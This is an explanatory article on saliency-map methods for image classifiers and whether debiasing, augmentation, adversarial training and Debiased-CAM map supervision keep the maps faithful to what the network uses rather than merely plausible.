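# Does Debiasing Training Keep Saliency Maps Faithful to What a Model Uses?

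## What are saliency maps, and what would make one faithful?

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives each part of an input a score that is supposed to show how much that part mattered for a particular prediction by a machine-learning model. For a photograph, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture, with the warmest colours for the highest scores. People use these maps to check what a model bases its answers on, as well as the answers themselves. For example, a radiologist who works with a fracture detector would like to know that it responds to bone.

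A saliency map describes one particular model. Developers may retrain that model so that its predictions hold up on blurred or dark pictures, or so that it stops relying on a feature it should ignore. Both count as debiasing training. Afterwards, the same photograph often yields a different map. The new map may show what the retrained model uses, or it may show only what a person, or a model working from cleaner pictures, would have picked out. The two kinds of map can look alike.

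### From class score to heat map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, called the class score, for each class it can recognise, such as "fish" or "dog". A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods mostly use the raw score, since a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Their layers slide small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The final layers turn the feature maps into class scores.

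In a linear classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights show which pixels matter. Deep networks are far from linear, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates one as linear near a given picture. The weights of this approximation are the input gradients, the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The saliency map plots their absolute values, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all.

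A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and that effect can be nil for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has gone flat by x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

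$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). But the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero no matter how the network uses it, because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

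Layer-wise relevance propagation, described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), divides the class score itself among the pixels. Each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 4 and −1 passes back 8 and −2. Negative relevance counts as evidence against the class. Conserving the total guarantees little by itself, since Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves it and still assigns every pixel the same sign as the prediction.

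### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level than the pixel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the map from the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still keep track of position but respond to things like object parts. Write y for the score of the chosen class, A^k for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of positions in it. The method first computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map, then averages over positions to get one weight per map:

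$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a small grid, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks. Software enlarges it to the size of the picture and usually rescales the values from 0 to 1.

Take two feature maps of four cells each, with weights 0.5 and −0.2:

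$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second filter responded strongly in the bottom right corner, and this counted against the class. The ReLU removes that evidence, so the finished map looks just as it would if the corner had been blank. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want only the features that raise the class score, and because the maps located objects less well without it. They also describe a companion map that negates the gradients, which here would put 0.6 in the bottom right corner and zero everywhere else. Computing both maps therefore recovers the lost evidence.

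The information that the ReLU discards matters when a model is retrained. Suppose further training moved the second weight from −0.2 to −0.5. The sum of the cells before the ReLU would drop from 0.4 to −0.5, but the Grad-CAM map would not change. In networks that average each feature map and feed the averages into a single linear layer, that sum equals the class score, apart from a constant.

For networks of that design, averaging the gradients does no harm, since the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map. In other networks it can mislead, as Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, a two-by-two feature map might have a 2 in both top cells, with a class score whose gradient is 4 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both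 top cells equally, although the score does not respond to the right-hand one. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives 8 and 0. They prove that for any network ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer marks only locations that raise the class score.

How much this matters in a trained network has to be tested. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the bottom of its input image. They started from a standard design, VGG16, and permanently zeroed the connections from the bottom nine of the fourteen rows of the last feature maps. Each cell in those maps depends on a wide patch of the image, so most of the image could still affect the output, but the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows could not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,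 the network had the right class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a network of the same design without the zeroed connections.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made composite pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone, which could not influence the network's score. Grad-CAM placed about 22% of its map's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) in the dead zone. A perfectly even map would place about 49% there, so Grad-CAM did much better than a map that ignored the network, but it still highlighted areas that could not influence the score. HiResCAM placed nothing in the dead zone, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, which includes many rows that could influence the score.

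In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method's definition of importance depends on choices about baselines, paths or rules for sharing credit. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. When a map looks wrong, the fault may therefore lie in the model or in the method. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that cleanly separated the two.

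### Three meanings of "bias"

Work on debiasing uses one word for three different problems.

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) trained networks to give a degraded image the same saliency map as its clean version. In their paper, *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, they use "bias" in the engineering sense of systematic image error, a distortion with a direction, such as blur, a colour shift or darkness. They state that they do not mean social bias. A camera with the wrong white balance that turns every photograph orange is biased in this sense, while random speckle is only noise.

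A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Hospitals often stamp a tag on their X-rays, and if most of the arthritic knees in a dataset come from one hospital, a model can score well by detecting that hospital's tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

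A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, or a stand-in for one, on which predictions should not depend. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the model labelled several female doctors as nurses. Gender was also acting as a shortcut here, so shortcuts and protected attributes can overlap. But using a protected attribute can be objectionable even when it does predict the label, for moral or legal reasons rather than statistical ones.

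The map developers hope to see after retraining depends on the problem. If the problem is blur, the model should still use the fish, so they would like the map for the blurred photograph to resemble the map for the sharp one. If the problem is a hospital tag, they want the map to change because the model should use something else.

### Faithful, plausible, or close to a reference

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work on language models often conflated, and the distinction applies equally to images. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Neither property implies the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They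 suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply directly to saliency maps. The first is that human judgement of a map's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. The second is that human-made answer keys, such as outlines drawn around the object, should not be used either, because they record what a model *should* use, and a faithful map of a mistaken prediction should look mistaken. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. The useful question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

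That leaves open what "reflects how the model arrived at its prediction" means in practice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention. If a map attributes 3 points of the class score to a region, removing that region should lower the score by 3 points, within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the intervention to be one that training prepared the model for. If part of a photograph is covered with a grey square, the score may fall because the region mattered, or because the training images contained no grey squares.

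Both conditions matter here. A Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 no longer shows how large any effect is, so at best it can predict which regions matter more than others. Debiasing training can also change which interventions are valid, because a network trained on blurred pictures, unlike an ordinary network, was exposed to blur during training.

Reference agreement is a separate property that measures how closely a map matches a chosen reference map. Zhang and colleagues use the clean-image map, which an ordinary model gives for the undistorted picture, as their reference, and they call a close match "faithful". A close match doesn't by itself show that a map is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The reference comes from a different model given a different version of the picture, and, as Madsen and colleagues note, even two equally accurate models can have contradictory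 maps for the same input. Zhang and colleagues write that the map an ordinary model gives for the degraded picture "represents what the CNN [convolutional neural network] considers important in a biased image". They object to that map because it misleads users and doesn't match what people expect, which is a complaint about plausibility.

Agreement with a reference can be evidence of faithfulness if the reference comes from experiments on the same model. Selvaraju and colleagues masked one patch at a time in each of 2,510 images and used the resulting changes in the class score as a reference. Maps from a sharpened version of Grad-CAM matched this reference weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.261, but better than maps from guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, which had a correlation of 0.168.

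A saliency map can be faithful and still look wrong to an expert. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on the hospital tag. Suppose its saliency map marks the tag and leaves the joint blank. A radiologist would find the map absurd, and it would disagree with a reference map from a model that had learned to examine joints. Yet the map is faithful because this model uses the tag, and it is the most useful map the method could give the engineer because it reveals that reliance. A map of the same model that marked the joint would be unfaithful, even though it would look far more plausible.

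Suppose the developers retrain the model, and its map moves from the tag to the joint. If the predictions now depend on the joint, the new map is faithful as well as plausible. If pasting the tag onto a healthy knee still flips the diagnosis, training has made the map look better without removing the model's dependence on the tag. Blur raises the same problem less obviously. A retrained network may give a map that fits the fish perfectly while its prediction depends on the angler holding it or the water behind. In each case the map has become more plausible and closer to the reference, but it may not be faithful to the retrained model.

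## How does training on altered images change the maps?

Developers who retrain a classifier on altered pictures usually set no target for its saliency maps. They change the training images, keep or adjust the labels, and minimise the prediction loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, so any change in the maps is a side effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on blurred or recoloured photographs works this way. Researchers have measured the effect on maps of three other kinds of training that also work this way: routine augmentation, mixed-image augmentation and adversarial training.

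### Why the prediction loss leaves the map open

Suppose a classifier receives only two pixels, and in every training picture the second is half as bright as the first. Three linear classifiers then give identical scores on all the training data:

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = 2x_2, \qquad f_3 = 0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2$$

The three classifiers have gradients (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4), so their gradient maps differ. Each map is faithful because the classifiers use different pixels, but all three have the same prediction loss, so that loss provides no basis for selecting one during training.

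Larger networks can also have the same loss but different gradients. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training pictures, while a gradient depends on how the output would change for slightly different pictures, most of which are not in the training set. Training on altered pictures adds some of them. If developers changed the second pixel at random, f₂ and f₃ would start to make errors and training would favour f₁. If they dimmed the whole picture, the second pixel would still be half as bright as the first, and the three functions would remain tied. An alteration therefore constrains the map only where it separates features that used to occur together.

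Grad-CAM maps can change in even more ways while the network keeps using the same information, because they also depend on how the network arranges its internal feature maps. Some networks average each feature map and feed the averages into a linear layer. If we shift every feature map in such a network one cell to the right and move the last column to the front, the averages stay the same, and so do the class scores and input gradients for every possible picture. But the Grad-CAM map moves by one cell, which is 16 pixels for a 14-by-14 grid over a 224-pixel picture. A Grad-CAM map may therefore move after retraining because the network uses something else, or only because training rearranged the feature maps.

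In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) built a small dataset in which many classifiers are equally good. Its points lie in a square. The two labels are equally likely in a central region covering a quarter of the area, and elsewhere one label has a probability of 90%. No classifier can expect to exceed 80% accuracy, and its predictions in the central region don't affect its expected accuracy. Lunk and colleagues trained some networks with the prediction loss alone and others with an added penalty on how much the output varies between nearby inputs, using between 100 and 10,000 points. Accuracy approached 80% with both kinds of training as the data grew, but the average gradient was orders of magnitude larger without the penalty, because those networks' decision boundaries were jagged in the central region, where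 they fit individual points.

Accuracy can therefore recover after retraining without the map returning to its earlier form.

### Routine augmentation and mixed images

Routine augmentation alters training pictures at random, for example by cropping, rotating or darkening them. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) asked whether training on such pictures makes maps as steady as predictions. They trained three network designs from scratch on ImageNet and reported mainly on one, ResNet50. They trained one copy with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen alteration to each picture, and another without it. The training commands for both copies also included random crops, flips, erased patches and mixed images, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding TrivialAugment to those. The two copies were almost equally accurate,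 at 80.28% and 79.89%.

Tětková and Hansen then altered test pictures in six ways. Changing the brightness, hue or saturation should leave the map unchanged, while rotating, shifting or scaling the picture should change the map in the same way as the object. For each correctly classified picture, they correlated the new map with the old one, after transforming the old one to match. They did this over a range of strengths wide enough to cut the probability of the right class by about 10%, and divided the stability of the map by the stability of the prediction. A score below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction.

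For the copy trained with TrivialAugment, plain gradient maps had a correlation of 0.47 under changes of brightness and only 0.13 under rotations of up to 18 degrees. Integrated Gradients scored 0.48 and 0.21, and the steadiest version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.92 and 0.80. The results were almost identical for the copy trained without TrivialAugment, so the extra augmentation did little to steady the maps. But the correlation compares maps pixel by pixel, so a grainy map can score badly even when its grains stay on the same object. Tětková and Hansen did not test Grad-CAM, whose coarser maps might score higher.

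Guided backpropagation gave the steadiest maps overall, scoring 1.01 for brightness and 0.82 for rotation. But it did poorly on pixel-flipping, a test that blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class probability falls. Tětková and Hansen cite earlier work showing that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the input picture and depends little on the network. A map that traces the outlines in a picture will rotate with the picture. Tětková and Hansen reported pixel-flipping scores only for the copy trained with TrivialAugment, so readers can use the scores to rank the saliency methods but not to tell whether augmentation made any map more faithful.

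Mixed-image augmentation changes the pictures more drastically. Mixup blends two training pictures, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one into another. The label changes in proportion, so a cat picture with a patch of dog over 30% of its area counts as 70% cat and 30% dog. In *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, Won, Bae and Kim (2023) used three measures to compare networks trained with different augmentations: alignment with people, faithfulness to the model, and the number of concepts in the network that people could recognise. According to Tětková and Hansen, Won and colleagues found that the augmentation used in training affects interpretability, but did not examine whether maps stay steady when the test pictures change.

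A saliency map's agreement with people and its faithfulness to the model can each change without the other. A network that often has to recognise a dog from a fragment, or with part of another animal in view, may learn to use different parts of the picture. Its map could then miss the dog's outline and still be faithful. A loss of faithfulness would be more troubling than a loss of agreement, because the map would be a worse guide to the pixels that drive the prediction.

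*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2022) shows theoretically that mixed-image training, whatever the mixing rule, acts like ordinary training with an added pixel-level penalty and a penalty on the first layer's weights. Every input gradient passes through that layer, so the penalties are one possible reason that gradient maps change. The penalties alone don't determine whether the new maps are more or less faithful.

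### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on altered pictures. Before each update, an algorithm searches for the small change to a picture that most raises the network's loss, without moving any pixel by more than a limit ε. By 2019 researchers had noticed that networks trained this way give sparser gradient maps, with high scores on few pixels, and that these maps follow the shapes of objects more closely. Two studies from 2026 add a measurement of the sparsity's drawbacks and a theory of its cause.

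*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). The table gives results for plain gradient maps, averaged over 1,000 test pictures per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The accuracy figures are for unaltered pictures in general, not just those 1,000.

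| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity (Gini) | Output-side instability | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
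| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The Gini index is 0 when every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 when a single pixel has the entire score. Adversarial training raised the index sharply on the first two datasets, where ε was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and barely changed it on ImageNette, where ε was 1/255. The networks became more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 4.8% to 54.3%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about ten points.

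### Where the sparsity comes from

Lunk and colleagues argue that the sparsity arises because adversarial training implicitly penalizes the gradient. Their argument is easiest to follow for a classifier with labels 0 and 1, an output f(x) between them, and a loss equal to the distance between the output and the label.

For a picture labelled 0, the ordinary loss is f(x). The attacker looks for the highest output within reach, so the adversarial loss is

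$$\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)} f \;=\; f(x) + \varepsilon\,\frac{\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)} f - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where B_ε(x) contains every picture that the attacker can reach from x and "sup" stands for the highest output among them. For a picture labelled 1, the attacker looks for the lowest output, and the same step gives the ordinary loss plus a term for how far the output can fall. Adversarial training with this loss is therefore ordinary training plus ε times a penalty on how much the output can vary around each training picture. Lunk and colleagues call the penalty a nonlocal total variation, written TV_ε.

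When ε is small, the gradient determines how far the output can move. The attacker's best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction helps. With a gradient of (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, this raises the output by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. As ε shrinks, the penalty becomes the average of that sum, known as the ℓ₁ norm:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

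It might seem that the penalty should vanish along with ε, since ε multiplies it. To show why it still matters, Lunk and colleagues add weight decay, a standard penalty W on large weights with strength λ. They then subtract the lowest achievable loss R* and divide the whole objective by ε, neither of which changes which network is best:

$$\frac{\hat R(f) - R^*}{\varepsilon} + \mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\,W(f)$$

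Here R̂ is the average loss on the training data. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, the first term grows without limit for any classifier that falls short of the best possible loss. The other two terms then determine the choice among the classifiers that achieve that loss. Lunk and colleagues prove that a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier in this group that minimises the average ℓ₁ norm of its gradient plus a multiple of a measure of its complexity.

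In the two-pixel example, the ℓ₁ norms of the three gradients are 1, 2 and 1.2, so an ℓ₁ penalty selects f₁, which uses a single pixel. Their Euclidean norms are 1, 2 and about 0.89, so a Euclidean penalty would select f₃, which spreads its weight over both pixels. Adversarial training produces the Euclidean penalty when it limits the Euclidean size of the attacker's whole change instead of the change to each pixel. The theory therefore predicts sparse maps for per-pixel limits but not for Euclidean ones.

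Experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which ignores the overall size of the gradient, so a map doesn't count as sparse just because all its values are small. Sparsity rose as the per-pixel limit grew, but stayed about the same or fell slightly with Euclidean attacks, and barely changed with weight decay alone. For a two-layer network that told frogs from ships, the index was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the penalty applied directly. Many gradient values were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero.

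The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and requires the attack limit and the weight decay to shrink in proportion. The exact match with adversarial training also requires a particular loss, not the cross-entropy that practitioners mostly use. The experiments used cross-entropy, some of them on deep networks, so the mechanism probably extends beyond the cases the proof covers. However, the theory covers only plain input gradients and doesn't show how adversarial training affects Grad-CAM.

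### Steadier in one sense, less steady in another

Bhusal and colleagues also examined whether a map changes when the picture hardly does. For a single-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth function, the gradient is H′(w·x)w. The difference between the gradients at two nearby pictures x and x′ obeys

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

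The map is steady when the weights are small and the function's slope changes slowly. The researchers expected adversarial training to help because it discourages sharp changes in the output. In their experiments, it helped in one respect. When they added random noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure on all three datasets.

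The instability column in the table uses a different measure, relative output stability. It divides the proportional change in the map by the change in the class scores, and takes the largest value among nearby pictures with the same prediction. A higher value means a less stable map, and adversarial training raised the value on every dataset. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the scores hardly change.

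Some of that increase may come from the formula. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, which makes the denominator smaller, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by its original score. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 0.5 to 1, and sparse maps contain many pixels near zero.

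Their remedy blurs the feature maps early in the network. After the first block of layers, a Gaussian filter smooths each feature map, a small learned layer recombines the results, and the network adds them to the original feature maps. This further improved structural similarity under noise, most clearly on ImageNette. Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the loss in output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10, and the gradient maps remained less stable by this measure than those of ordinary networks on all three datasets. A median filter did better than the ordinary network on Fashion-MNIST with gradient maps, at 10.01, but with Integrated Gradients it did worse than adversarial training alone.

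### A cleaner map or a more faithful one?

The measures of sparsity and steadiness don't test whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction. A method that always highlighted the same ten pixels would produce very sparse maps that were perfectly steady under noise. In the two-pixel example, the sparser map is also faithful because f₁ ignores the second pixel, but a trained network's maps have to be tested for faithfulness separately.

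Lunk and colleagues did not run such a check. In one of their examples, adversarially trained networks gave sparser and more structured maps of a hummingbird photograph even for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The maps had these qualities whether or not the photograph contained the class being explained.

Bhusal and colleagues ran a removal test called ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their neighbours and tracks how far the network's performance falls. The table gives the results as the removal score, and a higher score counts as more faithful. For gradient maps, adversarial training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, lowered it by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. For Integrated Gradients, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, and again fell by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST.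 This is some evidence of improvement on two datasets, but it is much less consistent than the gain in sparsity, which appeared in all six comparisons.

Even the higher scores are hard to interpret, because they come from different networks. A network that is more sensitive to missing pixels will lose more performance whichever pixels the test removes, which would raise its score even if its map were no better. Also testing each network on images with randomly chosen pixels removed would help separate this sensitivity from the quality of the map.

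People's ratings changed far more than the removal scores. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, without telling them which network had produced each map. The students rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision. Average agreement was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When they saw the three maps side by side and had to choose one, 58% chose the smoothed version, which one participant said "better matches the object".

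These ratings measure plausibility, since the participants could see the object but had no independent way to know what the network used. The participants also rated whether the map made them trust the network's classification. The average trust rating rose from 2.02 for ordinary training to 3.08 for adversarial training, although the adversarially trained network was about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures in both datasets.

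## Can a network be trained to give the clean-image map for a degraded image?

The prediction loss only loosely constrains a network's saliency maps, so developers who want a particular map have to train the network to produce it. One way is map supervision, which adds a loss term that pushes the map towards a target. Zhang and colleagues do this in Debiased-CAM, which trains networks on blurred, recoloured or darkened photographs with clean-image maps as the targets. They were inspired by the way people can often recognise things in a blurred picture because they have seen other things in focus.

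### How the training works

Developers first train an ordinary network on clean photographs and use Grad-CAM to get the clean-image map for each photograph's true class. They then distort each photograph by a known amount, such as a blur of a certain width, and train a debiased network on the distorted version. This network has to predict the label, estimate how strong the distortion is, and produce a Grad-CAM map close to the clean-image map. Its loss combines the three tasks:

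$$L = L_y(y, \hat y) + \omega_M L_M(\tilde M, \hat M) + \omega_b L_b(b, \hat b)$$

y is the true label, M̃ is the clean-image map and b is the true distortion level. Hats mark the debiased network's versions of these. L_y is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. L_M is the mean squared difference between the two maps, and L_b is the squared error of the estimated distortion level. The developers choose the weights ω_M and ω_b, which set how much the map and the distortion level count relative to the label.

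Suppose a map has only two cells, one over a fish and one over the angler holding it. The clean-image map is (1, 0), and the debiased network's map for the blurred photograph is (0.2, 0.8), so the map loss L_M is (0.8² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.64. If the network already gives "fish" a probability of 0.9, the label loss L_y is only 0.11. With ω_M at 0.5, the map adds 0.32 to the total loss, about three times as much as the label. Ordinary fine-tuning would have little to correct here, but Debiased-CAM would keep changing the network to bring its map closer to the clean-image map.

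Debiased-CAM's map is the Grad-CAM map of the debiased network itself. Zhang and colleagues write the Grad-CAM calculation as three extra layers, for the gradients, the averaged weights and the weighted sum. These layers have nothing to train, so training can lower L_M only by changing the parameters that also produce the prediction. If a developer instead trained a separate heat-map branch to copy the clean-image maps, the branch might become very good at finding fish while the classifier continued to rely on the angler.

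The link is easiest to see in a network that averages each feature map A^k over its Z positions and multiplies the average by a class weight w_k. Its Grad-CAM map is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

and wherever a cell is above zero,

$$\frac{\partial \hat M_{ij}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{A^k_{ij}}{Z}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat M_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

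Training can correct the map by changing the class weights or by adjusting the filters in the layers that produce the feature maps. If several layers follow the feature maps, the Grad-CAM weights depend on those layers too, and training has to differentiate the gradient used to compute those weights.

Sharing parameters links the map to the classifier only loosely. Grad-CAM's ReLU hides evidence against a class, so the debiased network could begin to treat the angler as evidence against "fish" without any change in L_M. Where the sum inside the ReLU is negative, the derivative is zero, so a cell that is wrongly blank gets no direct correction. Training could also lower L_M by rearranging the feature maps without changing any prediction. A user can later request the map for any class through a second input that selects the class, but L_M sets a target only for the true class.

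### The variants

Zhang and colleagues compared seven kinds of training. Single-level networks train on one strength of distortion. Multi-level networks train on photographs that are each distorted at a random strength, from none up to a maximum.

| Network | Training images | Terms in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | Label |
| Fine-tuned, single-level | One distortion level | Label |
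| Fine-tuned, multi-level | Random levels | Label |
| Debiased, single-task, single-level | One distortion level | Label, plus a map term that gradient descent does not act on |
| Debiased, single-task, multi-level | Random levels | The same, plus distortion level |
| Debiased, multi-task, single-level | One distortion level | Label and map |
| Debiased, multi-task, multi-level | Random levels | Label, map and distortion level |

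The single-task variants are puzzling because Zhang and colleagues describe their map term as non-differentiable. The software adds the term's value to the loss, but gradient descent cannot use it. Taken literally, this makes the single-task, single-level network identical to ordinary fine-tuning. They report that this variant improved predictions and maps less than the multi-task variant did, as one would expect. If it also did better than ordinary fine-tuning, something other than the map term must explain the difference. The fairest test of map supervision therefore compares the multi-task, single-level network with the network fine-tuned at the same level, since the two differ only in the map term.

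The multi-level network is more practical because users rarely know how blurred a picture will be. On blurred ImageNette photographs, it did almost as well as networks trained for a single blur level, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its accurate estimates of the blur. They did not train a multi-task network on many levels without the estimation task, so their results cannot separate the benefit of estimating the blur from that of training on many levels.

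### The five simulation studies

Each study measured how well the networks did their task and how closely their maps matched the clean-image maps. For classification, the studies measured task performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They compared the two maps using the Pearson correlation across pixels. Zhang and colleagues call this correlation "CAM Faithfulness", but it measures reference agreement.

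All five studies started from Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. In the ImageNette study, the researchers retrained only its last two blocks of layers. The earlier layers kept the filters they had learned from ordinary photographs, so any debiasing had to come from how the later layers combined those filters' outputs.

| Data and task | Distortion | Fine-tuned network | Debiased network |
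|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette: ten object classes, 13,395 images | Blur | Some gain in task performance and map agreement | Gains up to 2.33 times (task) and 6.03 times (map) those of fine-tuning |
| NTCIR-12: activities seen by a wearable camera, 44,902 images | Blur | Map agreement up by less than 44% | Map agreement up by as much as 229% |
| COCO: writing captions, 123,287 images | Blur | Below the debiased network | Map agreement up by as much as 224% |
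| NTCIR-12 | Colour temperature | Task performance about level, map agreement lower | Both higher |
| TransAttr: weather and light in outdoor scenes, 4,584 images | Day to night | Maps drifted more than the debiased network's | Maps drifted least |

The percentages, and the words "higher" and "lower", compare each network with the ordinary one. The ImageNette multiples compare the debiased network's improvement with the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised a correlation by 0.05, a gain 6.03 times as large would be about 0.30. A multiple can therefore be large because fine-tuning achieved very little. All the multiples and percentages for the debiased network are its best results across blur levels.

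On ImageNette, with images up to 1,000 pixels across, the ordinary network had the worst predictions and the least agreement with the clean-image maps at every blur width above 8 pixels. The debiased network did better on both measures, so bringing its maps closer to the clean-image maps did not reduce its task performance.

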